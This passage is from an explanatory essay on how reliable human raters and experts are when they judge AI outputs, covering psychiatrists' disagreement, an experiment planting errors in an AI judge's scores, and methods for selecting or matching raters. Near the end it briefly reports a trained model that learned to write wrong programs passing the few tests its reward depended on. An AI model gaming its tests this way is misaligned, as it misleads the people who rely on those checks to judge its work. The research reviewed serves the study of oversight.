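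Jafari and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in the ratings that reflects real differences between responses. They treat anything below 0.40 as poor. They also used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for less agreement than chance would produce. Four of the eight factors were:

| Factor | Reliability of one psychiatrist | Reliability of the average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
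|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 0.22 | −0.20 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.20 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

The psychiatrists' ratings differed in a consistent direction. Expert A averaged 4.19 across all factors, B averaged 3.76 and C averaged 3.64. On boundaries, which covers how clearly a response states the limits of an AI system, A averaged 3.82 and C averaged 2.13. C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. In an interview, C explained that a response earned a high score only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

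Jafari and colleagues therefore argue against averaging. The mean of A's and C's scores represents a standard that neither holds and nobody chose, so averaging is a policy decision, though it looks like a neutral calculation. It matters most where mistakes are most dangerous, since the psychiatrists' scores were further apart for responses about suicide (an average deviation of 0.60 points) than about ADHD (0.46). Longer practice sessions might bring the scores together, but only by getting some psychiatrists to give up a defensible view. Jafari and colleagues recommend instead that experts state their approach before they start, that ratings be kept separate by approach, and that strong disagreement be treated as a reason for human review.

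The reliability figures exaggerate the problem for a developer who trains on comparisons. Both measures are lower when one rater is consistently stricter, even though this doesn't change that rater's comparisons. On about 85% of random pairs, C would have given both responses a 2 for boundaries, so the averaged scores would rank them by A's and B's opinions alone. C's opinion that nearly all the responses fail would have no effect, which supports the argument that averaging discards something.

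Reliability can also be low because the responses were similar in quality. If nearly all of them deserve a 4, even small disagreements between raters lower the figure, and average deviations of about half a point fit that explanation. How C judged harm is also unclear. C gave the highest scores for severity and likelihood of harm, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that C saw the most danger. But they also describe 5 as the best score on every factor, which would make C the most lenient on harm.

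In terms of Coyne's three models, the dispute over boundaries is about what the developer wants. A developer could decide whether every response must include a disclaimer and put the rule in the instructions, and A and C could both apply it whatever their own views. The low reliability for correctness is harder to attribute to differing values, because the psychiatrists were supposed to judge whether a response fitted the clinical evidence. When two of those verdicts conflict, at most one can be right, and averaging them may not give the right answer.

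### When is an expert's intuition worth trusting?

Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein studied the skilled intuition of firefighters and others. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they looked for where their views conflicted and agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must contain reliable signs of what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those signs through long practice with feedback. They added that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

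Programmers often meet both conditions, since they can find out within minutes whether code runs. Psychiatrists who judge whether a message will help a suicidal stranger meet neither well. Months may pass before the outcome is clear, and they can't see what a different reply would have done. Jafari and colleagues quote one of their raters as saying "there's no blood test for a good response", and they cite a meta-analysis that found clinicians predicted suicide only marginally better than chance.

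Expertise is also narrow. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) reviews evidence that experienced surgeons have little advantage even on training exercises designed to resemble their work. It also describes chess experiments in which experts who had solved four puzzles with the same idea applied it to a fifth and missed a better move that weaker players found. Experts therefore have cues of their own that can mislead them, and they probably make similar errors because their training is similar.

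### Planted errors in an AI's scores

Experts might still defer less to an AI system than the people in the earlier experiments did. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested this with 12 people from Taiwanese universities, all with a degree and teaching experience. They scored 12 teaching videos in physics, biology, mathematics and computer science on ten qualities. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, stated how far they agreed with each, and could change their own scores. The researchers had warned them that the AI could be wrong, but had not told them that 26 of the scores were deliberate errors, each at least two points away from the AI's real score.

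If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counts as catching an error, the raters caught 44% of the planted errors and rejected 10% of the AI's sound scores. They caught 51% of the planted errors that praised a video too much and 40% of those that criticised it too much, and they caught larger errors more often than smaller ones. Dong and colleagues emphasise the probability that a rater agrees less with a random planted error than with a random sound score, which was 0.77. The raters could therefore tell errors from sound scores better than chance, but a developer who relied on them to report errors would still have missed more than half.

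The raters rarely changed their own scores, whether the AI's score was sound (17% of the time) or a planted error (21%). Of the scores they changed when shown a planted error, 17% moved towards the error. The AI's authority therefore did limited damage, but the study's design made errors easier to resist. Each rater committed to a score before seeing the AI's, so a gap between the two could alert them to an error. Dong and colleagues had also excluded planted errors that required outside knowledge to detect. Raters who see an AI's answer first have much less to compare it with, and Recchia's freelancers were nearly in that position because they had made only a quick initial guess.

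One of the videos contained an error that took knowledge of biology to notice. Its narration placed DNA copying in the first stage of meiosis, but cells copy their DNA before meiosis begins. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one wrote that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The raters were experienced teachers but not experts in biology. Averaging their scores would not have revealed the error, but the AI judge caught it.

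The AI's scores also raised agreement among the raters, from 0.38 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha. Dong and colleagues count this as a benefit, and the raters' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. But the researcher who set the reference scores had seen the AI's comments. Against references made only from the raters' own first scores, the improvement was 0.05 to 0.10 points. Agreement can also rise because raters who see the same advice make the same errors.

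### Selecting raters by their record

Developers therefore need evidence about individual raters, not just their job titles. The most direct method is a test with known answers. In *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025) gave ten graduates a 20-question reasoning test, then had them judge GPT-4's answers to 25 similar questions twice. High scorers disagreed with the answer key on 8% of the judgments and low scorers on 34%. High scorers repeated 92% of their verdicts, while low scorers repeated 45%, less than the 50% expected from random guessing.

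This is weak evidence for screening raters. The study had only ten participants, one doctoral student wrote the answer key, and a reasoning test naturally predicts performance on more reasoning questions. The result doesn't show that high scorers would notice a wrong drug dose. Tests like this are cheap, but each subject area needs its own.

Raters can also be chosen by their past accuracy, but in the made-up crowd with 40% cue-followers, this would favour the cue-followers, just as randomly drawn gold questions do. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (2015), David Budescu and Eva Chen proposed a better measure, comparing the crowd's score with and without each person on questions whose answers had become known. They kept only the people who improved the crowd's score and gave more weight to those who improved it most. With 1,233 people forecasting nearly 200 current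 events, this beat both a plain average and weights based on individual accuracy.

Their measure can also separate the two kinds of rater in the made-up crowd. Suppose the crowd's error on an item is the squared difference between 100% and the share of votes for the right answer. When a large crowd gives the right answer a share $v$ of the votes, one more right vote reduces the error in proportion to $(1-v)^2$, and one more wrong vote increases it in proportion to $v(1-v)$. A cue-follower's votes are right where the citation helps ($v = 0.82$) and wrong where it misleads ($v = 0.42$), so the average contribution is

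$$0.8 \times 0.18^2 - 0.2 \times 0.42 \times 0.58 = -0.023$$

The same calculation gives a careful rater +0.015. Cue-followers are mostly right when the crowd doesn't need them and always wrong when it does.

The developer can use this method without knowing what the cue is, but needs many more items with known answers. It would take about 300 ordinary items before 95% of careful raters showed a positive contribution, whereas ten gold questions on which the cue misleads are enough to tell careful raters from cue-followers. The method would also fail if the citation were on the right answer in more than about 88% of items, because cue-followers would then have a positive contribution and the developer would keep them.

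### Small crowds of good raters

The rater with the best record may just have been lucky. *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2014) recommends ranking people by some sign of ability, such as their accuracy on several recent judgments, and averaging the judgments of the top five or so. In simulations and 90 existing datasets, these small groups were accurate in a wider range of conditions than either the whole crowd or the single best person. Five can be enough because each extra person cancels less random error than the one before, and weaker judges bring in larger errors.

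Whether raters do better or worse than chance matters more than how many there are. In the made-up crowd, the five raters with the best records on a long run of ordinary items would all be cue-followers, who all vote the same way and are wrong on every misleading item. A majority of five careful raters would be right 84% of the time whether the citation helps or misleads. The mixed crowd of 11 was right 85% of the time overall but only 29% on misleading items, and it cost more than twice as much as five raters.

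By the same calculation, experts can be worth their fees. An expert who is right 90% of the time, whatever the citation suggests, is more accurate than the mixed crowd at its best size. A developer could pay this expert 11 times as much per item as an ordinary rater and still get better labels for the same money. But the 90% figure is an assumption, and the developer has to measure the expert's actual accuracy.

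### Matching questions to specialists

Nobody is an expert on everything a chatbot discusses. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) tested the benefit of sending each comparison to the rater best qualified to judge it. The study used four simulated raters, each reliable in one region of a simulated robot task and close to guessing elsewhere. Choosing the best rater for each comparison, rather than a random one, raised the average reward from 396 to 756 in a pole-balancing task and from 259 to 890 in a walking task. The pole-balancing results varied widely across the five runs, so the evidence for a gain is stronger in walking.

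The experiment shows the most that matching could achieve, because the researchers set each simulated teacher's expertise and so knew whom to choose. They acknowledge that nobody has this information about real people. The simulated teachers also guessed at random outside their specialism, so matching removed only random error. Real raters outside their field may instead trust an answer because it has a citation, in which case matching would also remove errors that raters share.

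Daniels-Koch and Freedman suggest estimating expertise from how much a person's answers vary across similar questions. Someone who always picks the answer with a citation would look very expert by that measure. *Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making* (2023) describes a safer approach, which divides questions into types and uses the results of past decisions to learn how good each expert is on each type. The number of known answers needed rises with the number of types. If a developer needs 300 to measure contributions in one subject, 20 subjects need 6,000.

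Some comparisons require more expertise than any one rater has. A question about how a tax rule affects payments for a medical device may need a lawyer and a physician, neither of whom can check the whole answer. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried to avoid such cases by choosing pairs of similar behaviours. This slightly improved performance in the walking task but reduced it in pole-balancing, possibly because the method favoured uninformative comparisons.

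### When no expert can check the answer

All of these selection methods need questions with known answers, so they identify people who are good at settled questions. Assuming that the same people are also good at unsettled questions is risky, given the evidence that expertise is narrow.

Developers can test part of that assumption with raters who know less than the available experts. Recchia's team did this by giving non-experts questions in law and medicine that had established answers. If a way of choosing or helping raters corrects their errors on such questions, a developer has some reason to use it on questions that are too hard even for the experts. That reason is weaker if the model's mistakes on the harder questions are of a different kind or more persuasive.

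Some checks depend less on human judgment, such as running a program against tests or seeing whether a forecast comes true. But Wen's trained model learned to write wrong programs that passed the few tests its reward depended on, and a forecast about the distant future can't be checked in time for training.

AI judges can also supply knowledge that raters lack, as the one in Dong's experiment did with meiosis. Dong and colleagues found up to 16 cases in which the AI seemed to have caught something that the raters as a group had missed, though some of these may be ordinary disagreements. The same judge overrated what appeared on screen by 0.67 points on average. When the AI and the raters disagree, someone still has to find out which side is right. A biology textbook can settle a question about meiosis, but if no textbook covers a claim, the disagreement shows only that someone is wrong, and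 the developer has to leave the item out of the training data or wait for a result that settles it.
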